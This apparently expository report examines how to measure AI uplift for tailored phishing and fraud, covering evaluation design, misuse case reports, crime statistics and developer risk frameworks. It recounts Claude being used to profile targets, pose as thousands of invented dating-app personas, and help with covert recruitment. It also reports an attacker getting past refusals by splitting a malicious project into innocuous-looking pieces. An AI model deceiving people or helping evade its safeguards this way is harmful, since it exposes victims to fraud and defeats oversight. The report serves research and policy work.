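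A model's refusal rate is poor evidence of its ability to help attackers, because preparing an honest message can look exactly like preparing a deceptive one. Someone who asks for a polite notice about new bank details may be Solheim's real supplier, and someone who asks for a summary of her public pages may be about to interview her for a job. A model that refuses every openly criminal request could still be very good at both tasks. Refusals have also proved unreliable as a safeguard.

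Refusals can distort tests of ability. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic's filters screened prompts about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering, and the system either refused flagged prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

Suppose the stronger model would build a correct profile for 80% of targets and the weaker one for 50%, and filters flag 30% of the prompts. The measured accuracy is $0.7 \times 80\% + 0.3 \times 50\% = 71\%$ if the weaker model answers the flagged prompts, and 56% if the system refuses them. Either figure may correctly describe what a customer gets from the public product, but both understate what the stronger model can do. An evaluator can help readers distinguish the product's performance from the stronger model's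 ability by reporting how many prompts the system refused or rerouted alongside the score.

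## What reports of real misuse show

Companies that run language models can study some real attacks by reading what the attacker asked for and what the model produced. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Investigators tried to judge uplift from such records, defining it as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it and considering speed, scale and depth. Nobody observed the same attackers working without a model, so the results are informed judgments rather than measurements.

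### Four operations that used Claude

An actor with links to Iran used Claude to build and run a system that researched hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. The actor already had a list of targets, and the system added public information about each person. Anthropic concluded that Claude made the collection and analysis faster. AutoProfiler did similar work in the laboratory, except that the actor here started from known people. The case shows that attackers want automated reconnaissance, but there are no figures for accuracy or time per person to show how well this system worked.

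A China-based operation aimed at Uyghurs in Syria comes closer to tailored deception. Claude matched people's accounts across platforms, profiled them by exploitable weaknesses, and helped plan several days of covert recruitment in Syrian Arabic. A person held the conversations while Claude translated the replies and gave advice. Claude refused several of the most serious requests. The operator spoke no Arabic, and Anthropic judged that the model had replaced both language skills and specialist staff.

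This is the clearest claim of a new ability among the four cases, but it depends on the baseline. The operator could not have gained this ability just by working more hours. A government could have hired Arabic speakers, so its uplift would mostly be saving money and time. Anthropic also calls the outreach credible, but that is an outsider's opinion.

In a third case, Anthropic investigated an actor whom public reporting links to the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard. The actor automated most of a phishing operation against governments and defense companies, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI collected public information for target lists, registered web domains, set up the servers, sent the emails and checked which ones had worked. People stepped in mostly to adjust the automated procedures. The actor targeted more than 20 organizations and obtained email from at least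 eight through one phishing campaign.

Anthropic describes the gain in this case as speed. That seems right, because an espionage service with enough staff could already do each of these tasks. A test of persuasive writing would miss most of the help, which went into preparing and delivering the messages.

A Chinese app studio reached far more people with a network of over 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 users while posing as more than 4,700 invented people. Users who had used up a quota had to buy credits to keep chatting. The studio also recruited real people, roughly one for every three AI personas, to make live video calls and do other things Claude couldn't. Anthropic found no new technique, but the operation was much larger than the romance-scam bot Anthropic had described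 in August 2025.

The messages come to about 169,000 a day. If a paid writer sent one message a minute for eight hours, the studio would have needed roughly 350 writers every day. Practiced chat workers may be several times faster, but the amount of labor saved would still be large. That labor is conversation rather than reconnaissance, because the users came to the apps themselves and the studio didn't need to research them first.

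Anthropic picked its cases for being notable and new, and warns that they aren't typical misuse. In a separate study, it examined a broader sample of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use was making attack tools such as malware, which 67.3% of the accounts did, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Because the sample covers violations of Anthropic's rules on cyber misuse, it may leave out people who only wrote fraudulent messages, so the figure doesn't show that deception is rare by comparison.

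### Mostly faster, sometimes new

Google describes a similar pattern. The February edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) credits AI with "productivity gains" in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. Government-backed groups used AI especially for the first two, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. By May, Google saw a shift from early experiments to industrial-scale use.

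Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) reports that attackers have the same objectives as before and that a person typically still directs the attack, while AI helps with research, writing, malware and sorting stolen data. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2026) adds that familiar deceptions still work as AI changes their speed, scale and personalization.

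The evidence that attackers mostly gain speed in familiar work is therefore fairly consistent. It also fits the experiment with 101 volunteers, in which automation saved a lot of time but did not get detectably more clicks than a human-written email.

It is less clear whether attackers have also begun to pursue different people. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said AI was making state surveillance cheaper but not changing whom governments target. Governments choose targets for political reasons, however, while criminals choose them for profit. Klein's observation is therefore little evidence against the prediction by Hazell and by Carlini and colleagues that cheap tailoring will expose ordinary people, such as Ingrid Solheim, to fraud.

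Anthropic also argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Most of its evidence concerns hacking. For example, one French-speaking activist used Claude to break into websites and took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns. The recruitment attempts in Arabic are the best evidence that the claim also applies to tailored deception.

### Attackers the companies don't see

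All of these cases come from services whose owners can look for misuse. The number of cases a company finds depends on more than the number of attackers:

$$\text{cases found} = \text{attackers using models} \times \text{share on the company's service} \times \text{share caught}$$

Suppose 10,000 attackers use models, 30% of them use one company's service, and the company catches 10% of those, or 300 attackers. A year later, 15,000 attackers use models, but only 15% of them use the service because many have switched to models on their own computers. The company, still catching 10%, now finds 225. Its count has fallen by a quarter while misuse has grown by half. The count can also rise when misuse hasn't, because a company that doubles the share of attackers it catches will report twice as many cases.

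A subscriber used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards and can produce a written dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned the subscriber, which ended Claude's help with the engineering but did not stop the finished platform, because it runs on local computers with a local model.

Fraudsters could make the same switch and might lose little by it, because the best downloadable models matched the best commercial ones in Wen and Li's identification tests.

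Attackers can also stay on commercial services and split up the work. The dating studio used Claude to write the conversations, another developer's model to suggest replies to the paid workers, and a third model for pictures, so no single company saw the whole operation. In another case, an Iranian actor was building fake login pages. Claude refused nine of the ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the actor divided the project into pieces that looked like ordinary web development.

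The published cases understate how many attackers use models, and nobody knows by how much. They could also overstate what a typical attacker gains, because companies publish the most striking examples. Someone who runs a local model may be an expert avoiding detection or an amateur with a poor tool, and the reports don't show which is more common.

### What crime statistics count

If models had made deception much more profitable, the effect might eventually appear in figures for fraud and phishing. Francia and colleagues cite figures from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), an industry coalition called the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), and Verizon's annual report on data breaches. Cybersecurity Dive reports a more recent count by Microsoft.

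| Source | What it covers | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| IC3 | Complaints to the FBI | Phishing and spoofing are the largest category; business email compromise has the highest median loss |
| APWG | Phishing attacks | 1,003,924 in the first quarter of 2025 |
| Verizon, 2026 | Security incidents and data breaches | Attacks on people remain a major concern, alongside software flaws and ransomware |
| Microsoft | Phishing emails it detected | 8.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 |

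The fraud that threatens Solheim's employer is business email compromise, in which a criminal impersonates a colleague or supplier, or takes over their account, to redirect a payment. This fraud often involves a pretext, but a high median loss doesn't show whether a model wrote it.

The counts are also hard to combine. Microsoft's is more than 8,000 times as large as APWG's, probably because one attack can involve thousands of emails. A year's growth can't explain a gap that large. Definitions vary even within one publication. Microsoft (2025) states in its *Digital Defense Report* that 28% of the breaches its incident responders investigated began with phishing or social engineering. A chart in the same report gives 6% for phishing and 10% for social engineering, presumably because it divides by a different set of incidents. Francia and colleagues conclude that, because of such differences,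 these reports can't show whether phishing is becoming more targeted.

The number of complaints can also change when criminals do nothing differently, rising when more victims come forward and falling when victims give up on getting help. Victims who never discover how a criminal got their password can't report the phishing email that caused the loss.

Victims usually don't know who wrote the message, either. In *Spear-phishing*, Lipson describes a fake invitation to give a paid guest lecture, which correctly identified the journalist's areas of expertise. Lipson believes that fraudsters almost certainly used AI to research the profile and write the approach. They may have, but a person could also have done it, since Lipson has a public author page and the expert in the German field experiment researched and wrote each email in seven minutes. Lipson also calls AI a major factor in the growth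 of phishing, citing a British government survey in which more than a third of companies and a quarter of charities had experienced it. Those figures show how common phishing is, but not what causes it.

Even a perfect count of tailored phishing would lack a comparison group, because every country got language models at about the same time. Much else also changed over that period, and police action alone can change the totals. Tycoon2FA, a service that rented out phishing tools, accounted at its peak for about 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked each month. Microsoft and Europol seized 330 of its domains in March 2026, and activity linked to it fell by 15% that month, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flagged 8.3B Phishing Emails in Q1 as QR Codes, CAPTCHAs Rise*. If the service were at its peak share, a 15% drop would cut all blocked phishing by about 9%, which could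 hide a moderate increase caused by language models.

Without a comparison group, it is tempting to credit AI with any increase. Microsoft reports that attacks on user accounts and other digital identities rose by 32% in the first half of 2025, and suggests that this may reflect more convincing AI-written lures. But the same report shows that more than 97% of such attacks were attempts to guess passwords, which involve no lure at all. If attacks rose from 100 to 132, fewer than four of the 132 were of any other kind. Lures could therefore explain at most about four of the 32 additional attacks, assuming that the 97%, which comes from April to June, holds for the whole half-year. (A successful lure may do far more damage than a failed guess, so these counts don't show that lures are unimportant.)

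### How 26 volunteers became a trend

The most widely repeated figure on this subject is that 54% of people click on AI-written phishing, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Microsoft published it in the 2025 *Digital Defense Report*, in a passage about changes in phishing over the past year, so readers could easily assume that Microsoft measured those rates in the billions of emails it screens.

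Microsoft almost certainly took the two click rates from the experiment by Heiding and colleagues. The sentence that gives the rates has no reference, but the paragraph's only reference, which follows a claim that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, is to the 2024 preprint of that experiment. All three numbers match the preprint. Microsoft's "4.5x increase" also fits, because dividing the rounded percentages gives 4.5, while dividing the underlying counts of 14 and 3 clicks gives 4.7.

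Each of those percentages comes from a group of 26 volunteers who had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, not from victims of real attacks. Because the groups were so small, the 95% interval for the ratio is wide, from about 1.5 to 14.

The figure lost more of its context as it spread. A summary sheet from Microsoft lists the 54% beside a statistic based on 15.9 billion attempts to create accounts. The headline of PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* compares AI phishing with "human ones", although Microsoft had written "standard attempts". In the experiment, the email written by human experts also had a 54% click rate, so the researchers did not find the difference that the headline describes.

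By April 2026, Microsoft was presenting the click rates as something "we are seeing" when attackers use AI, citing only its own 2025 report. It also called the difference a 450% increase, but a rate 4.5 times as high is a 350% increase. The same two rates appear as an industry figure in the survey of phishing text by Chen and colleagues. An assessor who finds them in an academic survey, a company report and the press may think that three sources agree, but all three are probably based on the same 17 clicks.

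## How to design an uplift study

Writing a planned study's main finding in advance, with blanks for the numbers, is an easy way to find gaps in the design. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a template. The sentence has to include the people and the task, the access to AI that some of them received, the change that access caused, the comparison group and the period. For tailored deception, an example with invented numbers might be: "Over one week, access to the model raised the number of office workers who gave a novice a test password by 2.9 per hour (95% interval 1.8 to 4.0), compared with novices who had search engines and people-search services." The field experiments so far measured clicks per message, so their results can't fill in this sentence.

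### The quantity to estimate

Call the people who play the attacker operators. Suppose operators with the model achieve $S_1$ successes in $H_1$ hours of work, and equally skilled operators without it achieve $S_0$ in $H_0$ hours. The uplift is then

$$\Delta = \frac{S_1}{H_1} - \frac{S_0}{H_0}$$

The hours should include the time that operators spend on profiles they later discard. A study should report uplift per dollar as well as per hour, because the two can differ a great deal. For example, an operator who earns $20 an hour might handle two targets an hour by hand and deceive one in ten. Using a model raises the pace to 30 targets an hour with the same success rate, but costs $4 per target for a deep search. Successes per hour rise 15-fold, from 0.2 to 3, but successes per dollar only about double, because total spending rises from $20 to $140 an hour.

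The comparison should keep all operators in the group they were randomly assigned to, even those who barely use the model. Dropping them would leave only operators who were keen to use it, and they may have been better at the task anyway.

### Sampling attackers and targets

The same model may help a beginner a lot and a professional hardly at all, so a study's result applies only to operators at the skill level it tested. Skill at deception is also separate from skill at using AI. For example, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 57 biology novices, some of whom had experience testing and prompting language models.

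Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. One expected a person who had never used AI to gain little from it at first, but much more after six months of practice. A short course may not close that gap. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices four hours of training in using language models before randomly dividing them into a group with models and a group with only the internet. Over eight weeks of laboratory work, 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image for the models to examine. A deception study should therefore measure participants' skill at using language models and at deception beforehand, then divide participants at each skill level evenly between the groups.

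Researchers can't recruit practicing fraudsters, so they use stand-ins such as students, sales staff or professional security testers. Paying them for each success would bring their motives somewhat closer to a criminal's. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives can change participants' performance dramatically.

The number of operators matters as well as the number of messages. One senior researcher wrote all the individually tailored human emails in the German field experiment, so the result could reflect that person's talent. If each operator works in only one group and writes to $m$ targets, the messages carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

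$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the variation in outcomes due to differences between operators. With $\rho = 0.05$, 280 messages from ten operators give the same precision as 119 independent messages, while 280 messages from 56 operators give the same precision as 233.

A pretext that works on academics may fail at a roofing company, so a study that aims to describe office workers in general needs targets from several employers and kinds of job. It should also include people with no public traces. An attacker can spend time looking for them and find nothing, and the study should count that time in the attacker's total hours.

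### Which stages to test

A deception has too many stages for researchers to test them all with equal care. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a framework in 2025 for choosing among the stages of a cyberattack by their cost. It works like a measure of inflation, which tracks the price of a fixed basket of goods:

1. **Fill the basket.** The researchers chose seven types of attack, including phishing, with the help of records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.
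2. **Find the bottlenecks.** A bottleneck is any stage that takes at least 10% of the attack's total resources.
3. **Test the model on the bottlenecks.** The proposed measures are time, success rate, the skill an attacker still needs, and how easily the model can repeat the task on many targets.
4. **Combine the results.** A "cost differential score" expresses how much cheaper the model makes the whole basket.

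To find bottlenecks, ten security experts at Google estimated the working days and expenses that 13 historical attacks would have required without AI. Preparing the attack tools took 36% of the resources on average, reconnaissance 19% and delivery 8%.

The possible saving follows from these shares. If stage $i$ takes a share $s_i$ of the cost and the model removes a fraction $r_i$ of it, then

$$\text{total saving} = \sum_i s_i r_i$$

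A model that cut the cost of reconnaissance by 90% would make the historical attacks only 17% cheaper. In the volunteer experiment by Heiding and colleagues, however, research took 23 of the 34 minutes a person spent on each tailored email, so cutting research time by 90% would save 61% of the total time. Rodriguez and colleagues chose the 13 historical attacks for their exceptional impact (one was Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment), so a study of ordinary fraud would need new cost estimates from people who investigate small frauds.

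The framework also covers more than its accompanying tests did. Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 hacking challenges, and it solved 11. Its success rate on information gathering was 11%. The challenges involved exploiting software, avoiding detection and attacking simulated networks, so they couldn't show how much the model would save someone researching a bookkeeper. The framework is best used to decide where an experiment is worth running, because a lower cost per attempt doesn't show how many attempts succeed.

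### Crossing research with writing

For tailored deception, the two obvious stages to test are research and writing. A crossed design tests both at once by giving target profiles compiled by humans and by models to both human and model writers, in all four combinations. Researchers randomly assign each target to one combination and send each target only one message, since an earlier message might put them on their guard.

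The numbers in the following example are invented. A person's research describes the right target 95% of the time, and the model's research does so 60% of the time. When the profile is right, 10% of targets give up the test password if a person wrote the message and 16% do if the model wrote it. When the profile is wrong, 2% give it up, whoever wrote the message. A person takes 20 minutes to do the research and ten to write the message, and checking the model's work takes one minute per stage.

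| Research | Writing | Passwords per 100 messages | Minutes per target | Passwords per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 9.6 | 30 | 0.19 |
| Person | Model | 15.3 | 21 | 0.44 |
| Model | Person | 6.8 | 11 | 0.37 |
| Model | Model | 10.4 | 2 | 3.12 |

A study that compared only the top and bottom rows would find almost no uplift per message. The middle rows show that the model is much better than a person at writing and much worse at research. Its writing adds 5.7 passwords per 100 messages when a person did the research, but only 3.6 when the model did, because good writing doesn't help when the profile describes the wrong Ingrid Solheim. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on another.

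The breakdown also helps predict how the next model will perform. If that model wrote no better but researched as well as a person, the fully automated result would rise from 10.4 to 15.3. A developer couldn't predict that rise from the top and bottom rows alone.

Successes per hour, by contrast, roughly double when only one stage is automated, because the other still takes up a person's time. Automating both raises them 16-fold, an increase of 2.9 per hour.

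For similar reasons, Lermen and colleagues ran the steps of their matching attack with and without a language model. They couldn't separate the steps of their web-searching agent this way because a modern search engine does some of the interpretation itself. A deception study would have the same problem, so it should give every group the same search engine.

All profiles should use the same form, so that writers can't tell who did the research. This puts human writers at a disadvantage, because they have to work from somebody else's notes. Adding a group in which the same person does the research and the writing would show how large that disadvantage is. Another group could receive the same pretext without personal details, to isolate the benefit of tailoring.

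### How many targets

Suppose the true success rates in two groups are $p_1$ and $p_2$. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

targets. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power.

| Difference to detect | Per group, 5% level | Per group, 0.5% level |
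|---|---|---|
| 10% against 4% | 280 | 475 |
| 54% against 44% | 390 | 660 |

The last column uses the stricter level that *Principles and Guidelines* recommends for new claims about the effects of AI, on the grounds that early mistakes can mislead a young field. That standard is sensible for a result that will influence a release decision. These numbers hold only if the messages are independent, so a study with few operators needs more messages.

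Detecting an interaction takes far more data than detecting a main effect. In the crossed example, about 340 targets per combination would be enough to show that the model writes better on average, but showing that its advantage depends on who did the research would take about 6,600. The guidelines' rule of thumb is that an interaction needs four times the sample, but this applies when the interaction is as large as the main effect. Here it is less than half as large, so it needs nearly 20 times the sample.

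A cheaper way to study the same problem is to have the model write all the messages, then replace the correct facts with plausible wrong ones in a randomly chosen half. Detecting a fall from 16% to 2% takes fewer than 100 targets per group. Invented facts are better than facts about a real person with the same name, which would disclose that person's life to the target.

Planning also depends on guessing the success rates beforehand, and experts can guess badly. Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core laboratory tasks. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The same could easily happen with phishing. If the true rates are 5% and 2% instead of 10% and 4%, a study with 280 targets per group has 49% power instead of 80%. A small pilot helps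 prevent this.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tested its protocol on volunteers and concluded that statistical power and hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies, which should aim for a rich description of how AI changes people's behavior. Description is valuable because chat logs and interviews can explain why an operator failed, and it may be all that is possible when each participant needs weeks in a laboratory. But phishing messages take little time to produce, and the claims people make about phishing are numerical, so description alone can't establish whether, for example, a model matches human experts.

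### Claims of equality

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two groups are equal. In the biology trial, 4 of 77 people with models and 5 of 76 without them completed the core tasks. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6.

To claim equality, researchers have to state a margin, the largest difference they would still regard as unimportant. They can then claim equality within that margin if the whole 90% interval for the difference falls inside it. If both true rates are $p$ and the margin is $d$, each group needs about

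$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.28)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

targets for an 80% chance of success. At a rate of 54%, a margin of ten percentage points takes about 425 targets per group, and a margin of five points takes 1,700.

Researchers should choose a margin that suits the success rate, and do so before they see the data. A margin of ten percentage points may be tolerable when the success rate is around 54%, but when it is around 4%, researchers would count a model that deceives 14% of people as equal to a person who deceives 4%. The margin should also apply to the quantity that matters. In the crossed example, the person's and the model's success rates per message are within one point of each other, but the model still gets 16 times as many passwords per hour.

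### Outcomes and scoring

A click is an early step in an attack, so the study should continue to the act that would cause the loss. An exercise can record that someone submitted a password form without storing what they typed. If an employer agrees, researchers could test whether a bookkeeper changes a dummy supplier's bank details. They should also record how soon the first recipient warns the company, because in a real attack the company might then block the remaining messages.

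Recording each step separately can reveal effects that don't show up in the final outcome. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps in the laboratory tasks. For 21 of them, the completion rate was higher in the group with models, even though the groups hardly differed in final success. The group with models also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. In a deception study, the steps could be finding the right person, getting enough facts right, delivering the message, and obtaining a reply, a click and a password. Progress on the early steps isn't harm in itself, so researchers should publish their choice of one main outcome before the study begins.

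Graders shouldn't know which profiles a model produced. Hong and colleagues had two coordinators collect laboratory samples under code names and mix them before anyone assessed them. Profiles are harder to disguise than samples because a model's prose may be recognizable, but a fixed list of short answers removes most of the clues. At least two graders should score each profile, and the study should report how well they agree. The target is the best judge of the facts, since she knows, for example, whether she left the choir two years ago. Operators will always know whether they have a model, so part of any uplift may come from greater confidence or effort.

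Spam filters can also change the result. Czybik and colleagues noted that the university's filter could have caught their emails because they reused sender names across the campaign. A test that submits messages one at a time would miss this weakness, which matters most to an automated attacker who sends thousands. One solution is to run the filter in a mode that records which messages it would have blocked but still delivers them. The study can then report success with and without filtering from the same messages.

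The study should also compare results with and without safeguards. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Such a test measures how much a model could help an attacker who got around its safeguards. Repeating the test with safeguards on measures how much the public product helps, and the difference between the two results is the protection that the safeguards provide. If the model refuses a request in the second test, operators should be free to switch to another available model, as a criminal would. Otherwise the study will count attacks that the safeguards only delayed as attacks they stopped.

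### When nobody wants to work without AI

Trials of software development offer a warning about the comparison group. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, found that experienced developers in early 2025 took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. In a second experiment, which began that August, developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more) (METR, 2026).

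METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The experiment therefore left out many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

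A deception study can avoid part of this problem by assigning the targets instead of letting operators choose them. It can also pay enough to keep skilled people in the group without AI. Giving that group an older downloadable model would make recruitment easier, but the study would then measure only the gain over that model.

METR's developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken when they worked on something else while an AI agent ran. An operator running ten agents would have the same difficulty. Dividing the total number of successes in a full working day by the length of that day solves this, because nobody has to time individual messages.

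The comparison group may use AI in secret, too. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the laptops and the network, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasional use. Some researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested ending the study with an amnesty, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay.

### Repeating the study

Models can change during a study. Participants in the biology trial gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed that a model refused more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. Developers could help by guaranteeing researchers access to a fixed version until the study ends.

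Even a perfect study soon becomes outdated. In a separate post on lessons from the biology trial, METR (2026) proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests that developers run on every model still predict real uplift well. The biology trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but most of the cost was fixed, so adding another model would have been relatively cheap. METR also warns that this schedule suits only releases that a developer can reverse, which rules out downloadable models.

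Repeated studies also need to distinguish the effects of changes in models from those of changes in targets, filters or operators. Each round could include a group that uses the same downloadable model, whose weights don't change. If that group's success rate falls from 10% to 7% between rounds, something other than the model has changed, and the researchers shouldn't attribute a similar fall in another group to a safer model.

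### What ethics rules out

The most informative experiment would send tailored deceptions to people who didn't know about the study, but responsible researchers can't run it freely. Francia and colleagues used an openly announced survey because a field test would have sent highly personal deceptive messages into real workplaces. Researchers who want realistic evidence have to choose among three imperfect groups.

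| | Consenting volunteers | Staff in a training exercise | Synthetic people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best use | Checking whether profiles are true and current | Observing behavior in a busy inbox | Counting false matches and invented facts |
| Main weakness | They expect a message | The employer has usually warned them | They can't be deceived |
| Main ethical problem | Friends and colleagues appear in their profiles | They may have no choice about taking part | Very little, if no real person resembles them |

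Volunteers can agree to some deception without learning its details. The consent form can state that they will receive misleading messages, mixed with harmless ones, at some point in the next three months. A long period makes them less alert than a short one. A debriefing should explain what happened, show volunteers what the operators found out about them, and let them withdraw their data.

Staff exercises give up individual consent to get more natural behavior. The employees in the German experiment couldn't opt out, because the university requires everyone to take part in its phishing training. An elected staff council and the data protection officers approved the study. Czybik and colleagues argue that it added little risk, since employees would have received generic phishing emails anyway and a person reviewed every personalized one. That defense seems reasonable for a conference invitation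 but would be much weaker for a message about an employee's illness or divorce, so such exercises can't show how well the most intrusive pretexts work.

The target's consent doesn't cover the other people in the profile. Participants in Francia and colleagues' survey supplied the first name of a coworker, who hadn't consented, and the researchers sent it to GPT-4o. They limited the intrusion by not asking for surnames or confidential projects. An operator who searches the web will find far more about Solheim's family and choir. The study can forbid messages to those people and use software to remove their names before anyone grades the profiles.

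Some privacy measures make the analysis harder. Czybik and colleagues never linked identities to clicks, which protected employees from punishment. But a study of whether wrong profiles cause failures has to link each profile to its outcome. A separate team could label each profile as right or wrong, attach only that label to the outcome, and then delete the profile.

An uplift study can also withhold material that would help attackers. Lermen and colleagues withheld their agent and its exact prompts, and Czybik and colleagues withheld the code that generated their emails. Readers can still check sample sizes, denominators, costs and intervals, which are safe to publish. Where material is withheld, an outside auditor could rerun the analysis and confirm that it produces the reported numbers. Studies should still publish their basic design, including how long participants had for the task.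 One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that developers often don't report whether participants had a day or a week, and without that information nobody can calculate successes per hour.

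## Where to set a threshold

A threshold is a level of capability, uplift or expected harm, set in advance, at which a developer or regulator must act, for example by delaying a release or restricting who can use the model. Without one, a well-designed study might show that a model helps an attacker collect 2.9 more test passwords per hour, but somebody would still have to decide whether that is enough to act on.

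### Four kinds of threshold

| Threshold | An invented example for tailored fraud | What a developer has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model compiles correct profiles of 80 out of 100 strangers | The model alone |
| Uplift | Novices with the model get three times as many test passwords per hour | People with and without the model |
| Outcome | The model contributes materially to fraud against a million people | The model's part in a described scenario |
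| Expected harm | The model adds $100 million a year to victims' losses | Uplift, the number of criminals who would use it, and what victims lose |

A capability threshold is the easiest of these to test, but a model can cross it without making Ingrid Solheim any worse off if a people-search service can already do the same thing. An uplift threshold corrects for that but requires recruiting a comparison group. An outcome threshold is based on an event that everyone wants to prevent, and estimating the model's contribution to it usually takes judgment. An expected-harm threshold comes closest to measuring what matters, but it depends on numbers that no developer has.

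The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, describes similar trade-offs for hacking in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). It adds compute thresholds, which are based on the computing power used to train a model. These are simple to apply but a poor guide to risk. They would be especially poor for fraud, since messages written by small models running on a single graphics card got clicks from 10% of the German university staff who were sent them.

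The Forum found that its members mostly use capability thresholds, and that nearly all of these refer to uplift. Several require "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift without specifying an amount. Developers therefore decide case by case, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions from the same result.

### Fraud in the companies' frameworks

Large developers publish frameworks stating which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model reaches a given level. Meta (2025) went furthest on fraud, listing "widespread economic damage" through scaled fraud and scams as one of three catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity. It also admitted that evaluation science could not yet provide definitive numbers for uplift.

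Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced that document in April 2026, keeps the outcome but rewords it as "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss" through fraud, extortion and scams. The 2025 scenario required a model to automate a scam from end to end, including moving the money. The new scenario lists victim targeting, messaging and other steps, joined by "and/or", so a model that automates only the research and the writing might count.

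Meta also lowered the threshold for the model's contribution. In 2025, a model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning that the scenario wouldn't happen without it. A model can now reach the high or critical level if it would "substantially contribute", which Meta defines as being a material factor. But the consequences of reaching either level are now milder. The critical level used to mean "stop development" and now means "develop with mitigations", and the high level changed from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations". The practical difference at the high level may be small, because the older document also called for measures to bring a high-risk model down to moderate risk.

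Under Meta's framework, a model stays at the lowest risk level for hacking if it solves fewer than 75% of simple challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each. Meta sets no such number for fraud. It plans instead to identify the largest bottlenecks in current scams, such as moving money through chains of accounts or running tens of thousands of fake profiles, and to write a test and a threshold for each. Those are sensible choices, because easier tailoring of messages adds few victims if criminals can't collect the money. Spear phishing appears elsewhere in the framework, as a skill that could help an intruder break into a company's network.

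Two parts of Meta's framework fit fraud badly. The framework includes only outcomes that are immediate or impossible to remedy, and it leaves gradual or partly remediable harms to other processes. Most fraud is gradual, and banks can reverse some payments, so the fraud outcome does not seem to meet Meta's own criterion. Meta also uses two inconsistent baselines, which could lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model is dangerous. An outcome qualifies if nobody could achieve it without general-purpose AI, but Meta's definition of an uplift study lets the control group use existing AI models.

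OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of severe risk and no longer includes persuasion. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal.

OpenAI (2026) brought manipulation back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to show how the company meets new legal requirements. Its examples of manipulation are influence operations and election interference, not fraud. OpenAI sets three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, because it considers monitoring after release more suitable than testing beforehand. The second cyber tier covers models that remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Automated phishing might fit that wording,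 although most of the examples concern software flaws and break-ins.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for fraud or hacking. Anthropic limits the policy to the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and leaves other concerns to its usage rules and separate compliance documents. Anthropic's compliance framework for California adds cyber offense but doesn't list fraud.

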